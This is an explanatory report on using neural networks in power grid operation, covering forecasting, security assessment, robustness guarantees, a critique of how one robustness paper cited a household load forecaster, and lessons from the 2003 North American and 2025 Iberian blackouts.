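# Neural networks in power grid operation: robustness, assurance and certification

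## How a power grid is run and where neural networks are used

A power grid is the system of generators, high-voltage lines, transformers and local wires that delivers electricity. It stores very little energy, so generation has to match consumption from one second to the next. A system operator, an organisation with a control room staffed day and night, keeps the two matched and the equipment within its physical limits. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), for example, handles about 1,250 generating units and more than 27 million customers, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025).

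A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from examples. Engineers adjust its internal numbers until its outputs fit past data. Operators already use such networks to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms. Researchers want to use them for more tasks, including judging whether the grid is secure, computing generator settings and controlling equipment directly. Much of the appeal is speed, since a trained network can produce in milliseconds an answer that a conventional calculation may take minutes to reach. However, a small error in a network's input can change its output sharply, and grid data always contain small errors. How much this matters depends on what the network is used for.

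### What operators keep within limits

All the large generators on an alternating-current grid turn in step, at a speed that gives 60 cycles per second (60 hertz) in North America and 50 in Europe. When demand exceeds generation, the shortfall comes out of the energy of the spinning machines. They slow down, and the frequency falls across the whole grid. A short formula gives the initial speed of the fall:

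rate of fall = f₀ × ΔP / (2E)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP the missing power and E the energy in the rotating machines. If a 60-hertz grid with 240 gigawatt-seconds of rotating energy suddenly loses a 1.2-gigawatt power station, the frequency starts to fall at 0.15 hertz per second. If nothing else responded, it would reach 59.3 hertz in under five seconds. At that frequency, automatic devices in Texas begin cutting off customers to save the rest of the grid.

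On 15 February 2021, power stations in Texas failed in extreme cold, and the grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, generators could have disconnected to protect themselves, and the whole Texas grid would probably have gone dark. Operators stopped the frequency from falling further by ordering blackouts for millions of people.

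Voltage, unlike frequency, varies from place to place. Operators commonly keep it within about 5% of its nominal value. If it drops too far, motors stall and draw more current, which lowers the voltage further, and the voltage across a whole region can collapse. Voltage that is too high damages insulation.

Current heats a power line, making the metal expand and the line sag, perhaps into a tree. Each line therefore has a rating, the most power it may carry. Power divides among all the available paths according to their electrical properties, so operators cannot send it down a chosen line. When one line drops out, its share shifts to the neighbouring lines almost instantly.

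The N-1 criterion is the rule that the grid must survive the loss of any single major component. Suppose two identical lines, each rated at 500 megawatts, connect a power station to a city. Together they could carry 1,000 megawatts, but the operator allows only about 500, because if one line failed the other would have to carry everything. (Short-term emergency ratings let operators go somewhat higher.) After a real failure, the operator has to adjust the grid so that it could survive another. In North America the rule has legal force through the standards of NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. Applying it takes a lot of computing, because the operator has to check the grid as it is and as it would be after each of hundreds or thousands of possible failures.

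### From milliseconds to a day ahead

Protection relays are the fastest part of the system. A relay measures current and voltage at one end of a line and, if the readings indicate a short circuit, sends a signal that opens a circuit breaker. On high-voltage lines the whole sequence takes roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds, which is too fast for a person to intervene. A relay can fail to disconnect a short circuit, or it can disconnect a healthy line and shift that line's load onto neighbouring lines.

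Frequency control works over seconds. Governors on individual generators let in more steam or water as the frequency drops, and batteries respond even faster. A central program, automatic generation control, sends corrections to selected generators every few seconds to bring the frequency back to normal.

Over minutes, the control room's software works out what state the grid is in. Instruments across the grid report every few seconds, but each has some error, some are broken, and their readings never quite fit together. State estimation finds the voltages and flows that best explain all of them. In its usual form it searches for the state x that minimises

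Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

where zᵢ is a measurement, hᵢ(x) is what that instrument ought to read if the grid were in state x, and σᵢ is the instrument's typical error. Accurate instruments thus count for more, and a reading that sits far from its expected value is probably faulty. The method needs a correct model of which lines are in service. On 14 August 2003 the state estimator of the Midwest's system operator could not reach a solution because its model had the wrong status for one line. Staff corrected the model but forgot to turn automatic running back on. The operator lacked a current picture of its grid for most of the afternoon, which ended in a blackout for some 50 million people.

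Security assessment uses the estimated state to check whether the grid would stay within its limits if a component failed. Static assessment solves the power flow equations once for each possible failure and checks for overloaded lines and voltages outside their limits. Dynamic assessment simulates the seconds after a fault in small time steps to check whether the generators would stay synchronized. Dynamic assessment needs far more computing, so researchers often propose a neural network as a faster substitute.

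After assessing the state of the grid, the operator adjusts it. Optimal power flow calculates the cheapest generator set points that respect the grid's physical limits. It minimises Σ cᵢ(pᵢ), where cᵢ(pᵢ) is the cost of producing pᵢ at generator i, subject to the power-flow equations and the limits on lines, voltages and machines. A security-constrained version also applies the limits to each failure on a list, so that the solution satisfies N-1. ERCOT says its version is slow enough that staff have to restrict the studies they run in real time. Large American markets run a simplified version of the same calculation about every five minutes and send the results to generators as instructions.

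The operator schedules power stations a day ahead because many need hours to start. It forecasts demand, wind and sun for each hour of the next day, chooses which plants should be ready, and holds some capacity in reserve in case the forecast is wrong. Errors are more often expensive than dangerous, because there are still hours to correct them. But if the forecast is far too low on a very cold day, there may be no plants left to start.

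### What a neural network is

A neural network is a mathematical function built from layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a table of weights W, adds another list b, and applies a simple operation such as replacing negative results with zero:

h = max(0, Wx + b)

The next layer does the same to h, and so on to the output. A load forecasting network might take last week's hourly demand, the temperature forecast and the day of the week as input, and output the demand for each hour of tomorrow. Older machine-learning methods generally need a person to pick out the useful features of the data. A network with many layers can find them itself, as Stewart, Yockey and colleagues explain in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (2025), a primer for utilities from Idaho National Laboratory. They list the long short-term memory network (LSTM) among the types used in grid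 applications. An LSTM works through a sequence step by step and carries a summary of earlier steps forward. The load forecaster that Kong and colleagues built in 2017 uses an LSTM to predict the electricity demand of individual households, and it controls no equipment.

Training sets the weights, which start at random values. The training software feeds in past examples, measures the average error between the outputs and the right answers, and calculates which small change to each weight would reduce it. It then makes those changes and repeats the process many thousands of times. Engineers then test the network on data they kept out of training. If the error is also low on that data, the network has learned patterns that carry over to similar data.

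Test results are usually reported as averages, which can hide large individual errors. A forecaster with a mean error of 1% over the 8,760 hours of a year could be wrong by 50% in ten of those hours if its error averaged 0.94% in the rest. The mean does limit the number of bad hours in the test data, since at most 2% of hours, about 175 a year, can have errors of 50% or more. But it doesn't limit the error in any particular hour, and for hours unlike those in the test, it doesn't limit even the number of large errors.

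Large errors also tend to occur when they do the most harm. Extreme weather is rare, so a network has few examples of it to learn from, and it is also when the grid has the least spare capacity. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki) reports that demand in Texas peaked at 69 gigawatts in February 2021, compared with 57 in a typical winter and 67 in an extreme one. That peak was a record, so no earlier Texas winter could have supplied a training example at the same level of demand.

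Steepness is a separate problem, because each layer can magnify a small difference in its input. Ten layers that each double a difference multiply it by 1,024. Ordinary training penalises errors on the training examples but does not directly limit how abruptly the output can change between them. Even a network with excellent test results can therefore produce very different outputs for two nearly identical inputs.

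### Robustness and two kinds of guarantee

The data a neural network receives differ from the true state of the grid because of noise, forecast error, missing values or tampering, and this difference is called input uncertainty. The nominal input is the input without error. A network is robust if its output stays acceptable for all, or nearly all, inputs within a stated range of error around the nominal input. Applying this definition requires specifying both the range and what counts as acceptable. For a network that forecasts demand, acceptable might mean within 3% of actual demand. For a network that assesses security, it might mean never labelling an insecure grid as secure, while tolerating some false alarms.

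"All" and "nearly all" lead to different promises. A worst-case guarantee is a proof that no input in the range gives an unacceptable output. With f for the network, x₀ for the nominal input and δ for the error, it states that

f(x₀ + δ) is acceptable for every δ within the range.

Testing cannot establish this except in very small cases. Even 20 uncertain measurements, each at its lowest or highest value, give more than a million combinations, without counting any values in between. This is why there is interest in verification, which means a mathematical proof about the trained network.

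A probabilistic guarantee bounds the chance of an unacceptable output when the errors follow a stated distribution D:

Pr[ f(x₀ + δ) is unacceptable ] ≤ p, with δ drawn from D.

A network that misjudges the grid only in a small region, one millionth of the range of measurement errors considered, has no worst-case guarantee over that range. But if errors are spread evenly over the range, its chance of failure is one in a million, well within a limit of one in 100,000. Random sensor noise will almost never fall in that region, but an attacker who can search for it and alter the measurements will cause a failure deliberately. A worst-case guarantee covers the attacker too, but only inside the range. If the proof assumes errors of up to 2% and a broken sensor reads zero, the proof no longer applies.

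### What operators use now

For safety, the type of network matters less than how its output is used. A person may read the output and decide what to do, another program may take it as input, or it may control equipment without human review.

Forecasting is by far the most established use. *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024) includes a survey of operators in which 48% reported already using forecasting of load and distributed resources (such as rooftop panels and batteries), compared with 9% for risk assessment and 8% for grid monitoring. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because surveys in this field are small and machine learning changes a lot in two or three years. For example, a 2022–2023 survey by CIGRÉ, the international association of grid engineers, had 109 participants, 58 of them from system operators. But a fivefold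 gap is hard to attribute to sampling, and later reports are consistent with it. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, still names demand forecasting and maintenance priorities as the main applications. Great Britain's system operator has worked with the non-profit Open Climate Fix on deep learning for solar forecasts, according to T&D World's *How AI Is Reinventing the Grid, One Algorithm at a Time*.

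Usually, staff look at a forecast and the scheduling software takes it as input. ISON (2024), an international network of system operators, reports that Australia's operator also uses a model of how wrong its forecasts may be to help set the level of reserves. If such a model underestimates the uncertainty, the reserve will be too small, even if nobody in the control room misreads anything.

ERCOT has published an unusually specific list of its tools. The two in use forecast the charge in the grid's batteries and the demand of large flexible loads, which are big consumers that can change their use quickly. Both update hourly and forecast the next two hours in five-minute steps, and the next day and week in hourly steps. The main forecast averages seven models, most of them built from decision trees and none of them neural networks. An LSTM, a type of neural network, supplies an additional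 forecast for some extreme weather conditions, where examples are scarcest. It is used alongside other forecasts, and a person reads the results.

| Use at ERCOT, August 2025 | Status | Where the output goes |
|---|---|---|
| Battery charge and large flexible loads | In use | Staff, through an internal web tool |
| Detection of abnormal market prices | In development | Staff who validate the market |
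| Weather patterns that make forecasts risky | Proposed | Operators, as a risk assessment |
| Correction of the predicted inertia (rotating energy) | Proposed | Another program's results |
| Behaviour of loads during disturbances | Proposed | Simulation models |
| Faster security-constrained optimal power flow | Proposed | The studies that operators run in real time |

ERCOT wants the price detector because its staff found that most price anomalies came from erroneous input data to the program that dispatches generators. The existing checks, which use fixed rules, could leave some problems undetected for more than six months. Bad input is therefore an everyday condition at a large operator, and it affects conventional software as well as neural networks. ERCOT also describes much of its data as incomplete, inconsistent and hard to access, and calls fixing this a top priority.

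There is much less evidence that neural networks are actually used for the faster tasks. Zheng of ISO New England, the operator for six north-eastern states, describes an exploratory collaboration with Harvard on generative AI for dynamic security assessment. The software would produce scenarios, run the simulations and analyse the results for engineers. For protection, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, lists deep learning that detects and classifies faults on transmission lines among its applications. Identifying a fault is part of what a relay does, but the entry does not cover opening the breaker.

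The American operators' published plans also don't include a network that moves equipment on its own. PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, and its chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), wrote in October in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid". The tools PJM hopes for would inform people by planning outages, refining forecasts, judging the health of transformers and checking how well generators follow instructions. A network could still reach equipment less visibly, inside a product that a utility buys. Stewart and colleagues point out that utilities acquire AI in commercial products and in field devices such as smart meters, as well as by building it, and that smaller utilities mostly buy. They single out autonomous protection as a use with consequences so serious that it may need a fallback and manual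 operation.

Much of the new activity in 2026 concerns planning, which leaves months to find a mistake. PJM already uses HyperQ, a tool from Google's Tapestry project, to review applications from new power stations. HyperQ checks, for example, the documents that prove a developer controls the site, and its findings go to staff. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reported in December that ERCOT is working with MIT on machine learning for the same kind of connection planning.

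The American government is funding much more through the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that applies AI to 26 scientific and technical challenges, including making grid decisions 20 to 100 times faster. The first-year cohort has 297 projects across all fields, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The programme's largest grid project with a published budget is a $14.2 million, three-year effort to build a "foundation model" of the grid, a large general-purpose network that others can adapt to particular tasks. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* describes a target of a billion simulated scenarios in 24 hours, or about 11,600 a second, chiefly to study where new loads could connect. Arizona State University leads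 another project, a scenario-planning tool described in ASU News' *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research* (2026). Genesis also funds tools for grid operations and for supporting operators in real time, according to Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026). None of these research projects has yet produced a tool used in a control room.

### Language-model assistants

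The definitions of robustness above do not apply to language models, the kind of network behind chatbots, without a lot of extra work. A numerical predictor takes measurements and returns a quantity or a label, so an engineer can state a range of input error and a limit on the output. A language model takes and produces text, for which there is no obvious way to measure input error or set an output limit.

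Current uses are mostly clerical. The operators in ISON describe assistants that answer employees' questions about company policies and desk procedures. According to Stewart and colleagues, Dairyland Power Cooperative, an American rural utility, has a private system called VoltWrite, which it offers to other cooperatives and which field inspectors can use through augmented-reality glasses. Record-keeping lags even for these uses. One expert told Wilden that few utilities could later trace an AI system's inputs and actions, or the reasons behind them.

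Proposals for the control room are more ambitious. ERCOT suggests that language models could interpret the state of the grid and recommend emergency actions such as cutting off load, but concedes that they are less reliable in critical uses because they are probabilistic and handle physical principles poorly. At the National Laboratory of the Rockies, Kroposki and colleagues have developed eGridGPT, which pairs a language model with a digital twin, a simulation that mirrors the real grid. The pairing makes sense because the simulation can do the physics while the language model handles the request and the explanation. The system's intended uses include automating outage studies, at 1,000 scenarios in half an hour, and sorting alarms, which can arrive at 1,000 an hour.

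SEA-IT, a companion tool for alarms, gives advice that can come close to control. In Kroposki's illustration, the assistant reports that frequency is falling and prompts the operator to answer yes or no to redispatching generation. The operator makes the decision, but in an emergency may have only seconds to consider the advice before a single keystroke moves the generators.

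## The Kong et al. forecaster and the claim that sensitivity is intolerable

Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, write that many neural networks are highly sensitive to uncertainty in their inputs, and that this is "absolutely intolerable" when networks operate safety-critical systems such as the power grid. The claim motivates their method, which bounds the chance that random noise changes a network's answer. Their experiments use networks that recognise handwritten digits, so the only link between the claim and an actual grid is a citation, "Kong et al., 2017".

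The reference list gives the cited work as Kong, Dong and colleagues (2019), *Short-Term Residential Load Forecasting Based on LSTM Recurrent Neural Network*. The paper appeared online in 2017 and in a journal issue in January 2019, which explains the two dates. Its model forecasts household demand but does not control anything, and the experiments tested its accuracy, not its robustness.

### What Kong and colleagues built

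A single household's demand is harder to forecast than a city's because it jumps whenever somebody switches on an oven, while a city's follows the clock and the weather fairly closely. Kong and colleagues chose an LSTM for household forecasting. They wanted it to learn the residents' life patterns, according to Alden, Gong and colleagues in *LSTM Forecasts for Smart Home Electricity Usage*.

The summary that an LSTM carries forward is a list of stored numbers, the cell state c. At each step t, the network updates it:

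cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × gₜ

Here cₜ₋₁ is the state from the step before, and gₜ is new information computed from the latest input and the previous output. The forget gate fₜ and the input gate iₜ are numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much of the old state stays and how much of the new information enters. A further gate, oₜ, determines how much of the state reaches the output:

hₜ = oₜ × tanh(cₜ)

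The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. If the forget gate stays at 0.9, about 28% of a stored value remains after 12 steps (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28), so consumption from several hours ago can still influence the forecast. Simpler recurrent networks have difficulty learning links this long because the training signal shrinks exponentially with the number of steps.

The household forecaster has two layers of 20 units. It takes 2, 6 or 12 half-hours of history and predicts the next half-hour. Alhussein, Aurangzeb and Haider (2020), in *Hybrid CNN-LSTM Model for Short-Term Individual Household Load Forecasting*, later rebuilt it to compare it with their own network. In their comparison, the input for each half-hour is the household's consumption, the time of day, the day of the week and a holiday marker, with no weather data.

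The data come from smart meters in Smart Grid Smart City, an Australian government project with about 10,000 customers. The test used 69 of these customers, all with hot water systems. In the rebuilt version, the data span 92 winter days in 2013, and only the last nine or so are for testing. The results are therefore weak evidence about other seasons or other kinds of household.

The usual measure of accuracy is the mean absolute percentage error:

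MAPE = average of |forecast − actual| / actual

The LSTM's error averaged 44.06% across the households with 12 half-hours of history and 44.39% with only two, so the extra history hardly helped. The LSTM beat every rival method, including a conventional neural network, k-nearest neighbours (which looks up similar past situations), an extreme learning machine (a fast-training network with a single hidden layer) and a hybrid method that selects its inputs automatically. Alhussein and colleagues replicated the result closely, getting 44.68% when they ran the LSTM themselves. Their own network, which adds layers that pick out short patterns, reduced the error to 40.38%.

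Kong and colleagues forecast the households' combined demand more accurately than individual households' demand, as Alden and colleagues note. Results collected in *Short Term Electricity Load Forecasting on Varying Levels of Aggregation* (2014) give an idea of how much scale matters. Hour-ahead errors were 15% to 30% for three homes that each used about 1.5 kilowatt-hours in an hour, and 0.7% to 3.5% for loads more than a million times larger.

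### A large error is not the same as sensitivity

The average error of 44% is high partly because it is measured as a percentage of actual use. If a household uses 0.1 kilowatt-hours in half an hour and the forecast was 0.3, the error is 200%, though the difference would run a kettle for only about five minutes. Alhussein and colleagues found that one household had a large error because it used almost no electricity during the test days.

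Much of the rest comes from missing information. In another of the 69 households, consumption rose after 6 p.m. in the training data but fell sharply at that hour in the test data. The best of the methods compared had an average error of 51% for this household. The error arose because the household had changed its habits, not because anyone had tampered with the inputs or the network had magnified a small mistake. *Short-term Load Forecasting at Different Aggregation Levels with Predictability Analysis* (2019) gives the similar example of a family about to go on holiday. Past consumption contains no sign of the trip, so errors for small groups of homes stay large whatever the technique. Alden and colleagues tried LSTMs on four other sets of household data and got hour-ahead errors between 31% and 107%.

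A forecast can also be insensitive to input errors and still be poor. A program that always predicts a household's average consumption ignores its recent inputs, so errors in them can't affect it, but it will miss every peak. Measuring sensitivity requires altering the inputs and seeing how much the output changes. In the comparison by Alhussein and colleagues, the LSTM forecast tall peaks at times when consumption had none. This is the closest thing to a warning sign in their comparison, but they didn't trace the peaks to errors in the inputs.

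### What the same group cites elsewhere

In a related paper that the Berkeley group published in April 2020, *Tightened Convex Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification*, Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2020) write that neural networks are finding uses in the control of safety-critical systems, and cite three works for the grid. Two predict energy demand, and one of these is again the household forecaster. The third is DeepOPF, by Pan, Zhao and Chen (2019), which uses a neural network to compute generator set points in a simplified form of optimal power flow. DeepOPF would have been a much better citation for the later claim, because generators could at least follow its output.

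Anderson and Sojoudi's *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty*, also from October 2020, again calls sensitivity "intolerable", but it uses autonomous vehicles as the example and doesn't mention the household forecaster. The general claim evidently doesn't depend on the forecaster. The citation was probably careless rather than uninformed, since Sojoudi knows the field and had co-written a 2019 paper on cyber threats to grid operation. A more charitable reading is that the citation reflects the abstract by Kong and colleagues, which says household forecasts will matter more and more for planning and operating the grid. But producing forecasts to help people operate a grid is still quite different from operating it.

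### The argument in steps

For sensitivity to cause harm on the grid, five things have to be true together:

1. The network's inputs differ from the true state of the grid.
2. The network turns this difference into a large error in its output.
3. The output leads to an action.
4. The action can cause harm.
5. Nothing else corrects the error in time.

The sentence about intolerable sensitivity directly supports only the first two, and the word "operate" assumes the rest.

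We can safely assume that the household forecaster will receive imperfect inputs. Forecasting researchers treat them as a normal problem. For example, Freihat (2025), in *Electric Load Forecasting using Machine Learning for Peak Demand Management*, designed a forecaster for a Saudi city to cope with missing or noisy data. With 12 half-hours of history, one bad meter reading stays in the input for six hours and can affect 12 forecasts in a row.

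How much the network magnifies such an error is unknown. But each output of the last LSTM layer lies between −1 and 1, so if the final layer only weights and adds these outputs, the forecast can't exceed a fixed value, though it could still change abruptly below that value.

The argument fails at the next step, because nothing on the grid acts on the forecast. Customers could use forecasts to move their consumption to off-peak hours, as Alhussein and colleagues suggest, and an error might then lead someone to run a washing machine at the wrong time. But an error of one kilowatt is only one part in 69 million of the peak demand in Texas in February 2021, and ordinary frequency control would absorb it.

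### When household errors add up

A utility could add up thousands of household forecasts to plan for a whole region. The danger then depends mainly on whether the errors are independent. Suppose each of n households uses 1 kilowatt on average, and the forecast for each has a typical error (a standard deviation) of 0.44 kilowatts. If the errors are independent, overestimates partly cancel underestimates, and the total has a typical error of

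0.44 × √n kilowatts.

For 69 households this is about 3.7 kilowatts, or 5% of their demand. For a million households it is 440 kilowatts, or only 0.04%.

A shared error doesn't cancel. If a wrong holiday marker makes every forecast 10% too low, the total is 10% too low for any number of households. Missing readings that software replaces with zeros could have a similar effect. In general, if ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two households, the typical error as a fraction of the total is

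0.44 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

This error never falls below 0.44 × √ρ, however large n becomes. A correlation of just 0.0005, far too small to notice between two neighbours, leaves an error of about 1%. Forecasts for very large loads are off by 0.7% to 3.5%, many times the 0.04% that independent errors would give. The comparison is rough, because those forecasts used other data and methods, but it suggests that nearly all the error at that scale is shared.

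Using one network for many households adds another shared cause of error, since a flaw in the network affects all of them. Alhussein and colleagues sorted the 69 households into 15 groups with similar habits and trained one network for each group. In that test, sharing networks also reduced accuracy, with an average error of 44.76% compared with 40.38% for separate networks.

### From a forecast error to a shortage of reserves

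Operators do act on a system-wide forecast. They use it to schedule power stations and, as *Short-Term Load Forecasting* (Ullah, Ahsan et al., 2024) notes, to manage reserves. Errors usually just cost money. The survey *Short-Term Electricity-Load Forecasting by Deep Learning* (2024) cites 1984 data from a British electricity company implying that a 1% reduction in forecasting error could save £10 million a year.

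The harm becomes physical when the forecast error uses up the reserve. Suppose demand at 6 p.m. tomorrow will be 50,000 megawatts. The operator schedules enough capacity to meet the forecast plus 3,000 megawatts of reserve, of which 1,200 must cover the loss of the largest power station. The weather forecast for that cold evening is 2°C too warm, and demand rises by 600 megawatts for each degree the temperature falls. One neural network has learned this relationship correctly. Another overestimates the effect around this temperature, and its forecast rises by 1,500 megawatts per degree. Given the correct temperature, both would forecast 50,000 megawatts.

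| Megawatts | Correct slope (600 per degree) | Too steep (1,500 per degree) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 48,800 | 47,000 |
| Scheduled capacity | 51,800 | 50,000 |
| Reserve left at 6 p.m. | 1,800 | 0 |
| After losing the largest station | 600 spare | 1,200 short |

With the steep network, customers still have power at 6 p.m., but every scheduled generator is at full output and the grid no longer meets the N-1 criterion. If the largest station then fails, the governors have no spare capacity, and the frequency falls until automatic devices disconnect customers.

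Even the network with the correct slope passes on part of the weather error, because nothing in its input distinguishes a wrong temperature from a real change in the weather. Making it less sensitive could be just as dangerous. If the evening is 5°C colder than usual, a network that ignores temperature will forecast 47,000 megawatts, the same as the steep network, despite being perfectly robust to errors in the weather forecast. A demand forecaster should be about as sensitive to temperature as demand itself is, and sensitivity does damage only when it exceeds that level.

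The operator also has several ways to catch or make up for the error. Averaging several models, as ERCOT does for some of its forecasts, reduces the effect of any one model's error. If the steep network were one of seven and the other six had the correct slope, the average would be about 1,460 megawatts too low, and the remaining reserve would still cover the largest station. Later weather forecasts will probably be better. The operator can also start fast gas turbines, import power from neighbouring grids or pay large consumers to use less. However, these options tend to become unavailable at the same time in extreme cold, when neighbours are short of power too and some of the turbines won't start. A sensitive system-wide forecaster is therefore dangerous if its error can exceed the reserve plus whatever the operator can still add before the peak.

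### When the network acts directly

There is much less time to correct a controller's errors than a forecaster's. If software sent the set points from a network like DeepOPF straight to generators, bad set points could overload a line within minutes. As a safeguard, a conventional program can solve the power flow equations once for the proposed set points and reject them if they break a limit. This check takes much less computing than finding the cheapest set points from scratch.

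Protection is harder, because a relay has only milliseconds to act. Suppose a neural network in a relay receives a distorted current measurement, labels a healthy line as faulty and opens the breaker. A grid that meets the N-1 criterion should survive the loss of that line. The greater danger is that many relays run the same neural network. A single disturbance could distort the measurements at several relays and cause them to disconnect several lines at once, which N-1 doesn't cover. In the earlier example of two lines between a power station and a city, disconnecting both would cut off the station.

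"Absolutely intolerable" is therefore too strong for neural networks on the grid in general, and the household forecaster does not support it. Sensitivity is unacceptable in the narrower case where plausible input errors can lead to a harmful action that the rest of the grid cannot absorb or correct in time. The household forecaster passes this test easily. Whether a system-wide forecaster passes depends on the reserves behind it, and a fast controller needs either evidence about the network itself or an independent safeguard that is just as fast. The EU's AI Act also looks at function, and treats AI in electricity supply as high-risk when it serves as a safety component.

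## Working out the hazards and the input errors a network must withstand

Before approving a neural network for the grid, an engineer needs to know what harm a wrong output could cause. That harm determines which input errors matter and how much effort is worth spending to rule them out.

### Four questions for each use

The engineer asks what the output can change, how fast harm would follow, whether anyone could reverse it, and what independent protection would remain.

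An output can also be late or missing. Stewart and colleagues therefore divide the performance of a grid AI system into availability, accuracy and delay. If software that locates faults stops working, staff can probably locate them by hand. But software that must adjust a battery within one second is useless, however accurate, if its data take five seconds to arrive.

The table applies the questions to four uses. The times are rough, and an operator would replace them with figures for its own grid.

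| Use | Most dangerous output | Time until harm | Can operators reverse it? | Remaining protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day-ahead demand forecaster | Far too low before a peak | Hours | Usually, while spare plants can still start | Reserves, later forecasts, imports |
| Security classifier | "Secure" for a grid that could not survive a failure | None until something fails, then seconds to minutes | Yes before the failure, often not after it | Conventional security assessment, if it still runs |
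| Set-point calculator | Set points that overload a line | Minutes | Yes, until the line disconnects | Power flow check before sending, line relays |
| Voltage controller | Pushes voltage further outside its limits | Seconds | Only until generators start disconnecting | Relays, which protect equipment but may disconnect generators |

The most dangerous error is usually in one direction, such as labelling an unsafe state safe, and an accuracy figure can hide how often it happens. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, trained a security classifier for a small test grid with nine buses (points where lines, generators or loads connect). It classified 98.3% of 1,500 test cases correctly, but 11 of the 322 cases it labelled safe were unsafe, about one in 29. The rate in a control room would differ, because the researchers spread their cases evenly over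 the possible conditions instead of taking them from real operation.

The last column needs the most care. A conventional power flow check will catch a set-point calculator's own mistakes, but if the check and the network both get their data from the same state estimator, a line wrongly recorded as in service causes errors in both. For each protection, the engineer should look for a single fault that could both disable it and cause the network to err.

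### August 2003: operators without warnings

Software can be unsafe even if it only advises people and moves no equipment, as the North American blackout of 14 August 2003 showed. The software that failed then did the kind of work that researchers now propose for neural networks, although official investigators attribute neither this blackout nor the Iberian one of 2025 to a neural network.

Two wrong line statuses, the first described earlier, disabled the state estimator of MISO, the Midwest's system operator, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*. At about 14:40, MISO staff discovered that the estimator's automatic runs, normally every five minutes, were still off. By then a second line, in a neighbouring area, had touched a tree and disconnected. MISO's model did not receive that line's status automatically, so the estimator failed again.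 At 15:09 an operator mistakenly told the engineer that the line was in service, and the engineer spent another 20 minutes trying to make the model fit. The tools were fully working again at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade began.

Meanwhile, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, had stalled shortly after 14:14. The rest of the control system mostly continued to collect valid measurements, but operators received no alarms, and the system had no alarm to signal that the software had failed. The program was still stalled when it transferred to a backup computer, which failed 13 minutes later. The computer support staff received automatic pages but did not tell the control room. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility phoned about a line that had briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy had no record of the disconnection. Its operators discounted this and other warnings because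 they relied on outdated information.

The investigators later simulated more than 800 possible failures and found that, until 15:05, the grid could have survived any one of them. Then a FirstEnergy line disconnected, and the grid no longer met the N-1 criterion. FirstEnergy did not routinely check whether the grid met this criterion, and MISO was unable to. By 15:46, only cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might still have prevented the blackout. The blackout affected 61,800 megawatts, according to the *Interim Report* (2003).

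A neural network could fail in the same way. If a security classifier froze while displaying "secure", its screen would look the same as it does when the grid is secure. The list of hazards should therefore include an output that has stopped updating, and the display should show the age of the data used to produce the output.

### April 2025: 24 seconds

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was a failure of voltage control. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without delivering net energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, while lightly loaded lines raise it by producing reactive power.

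ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) gives the sequence of events in the Iberian blackout. At 12:32:57 the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation around Granada. It lost another 727 megawatts in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 more across several provinces a second later. Generators that disconnected no longer absorbed reactive power, so the voltage rose and more generators disconnected. At 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first loss, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected. Restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to the trade publication Digital Substation.

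The panel found no single cause. Many renewable plants kept a fixed ratio between reactive and real power, so they did not respond to changes in voltage. Some conventional power stations did not provide the voltage support expected of them. Operators switched shunt reactors (large coils that absorb reactive power) by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest. Operators had rightly disconnected reactors earlier, when oscillations on the grid caused low voltage, but this left the grid less protected against high voltage.

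Some of the independent protection also spread the collapse, because relays disconnected generators to protect them from high voltage. Automatic load shedding, which cuts off customers to stop the frequency from falling, operated but could not stop a collapse caused by overvoltage. It can even raise the voltage further, according to the *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry. Writing "relays" or "load shedding" in the last column of the table is therefore not enough, because each protection has to work against the particular harm in that row.

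EPRI also counts more than 100 manual switching actions that affected voltage that morning. It notes that advisory tools typically run every five or ten minutes, so rapid switching can outpace them. Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power stations in Spain, paid for the review and have an interest in who is blamed, but that doesn't undermine the point about timing. A tool that runs every five minutes has an 8% chance of running in a given 24 seconds. It might have helped earlier, since the first large voltage swings came at about 10:30.

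A fast voltage controller might have helped in those final seconds, but it wouldn't have needed to be a neural network. EPRI describes conventional automatic switching of such equipment as effective but not widely used in Spain.

### How inputs go wrong, and by how much

Once the dangerous outputs are known, the engineer lists the input errors that could cause them and specifies the size of each. Some errors can be described by a range or a probability distribution, while others need a list of separate cases.

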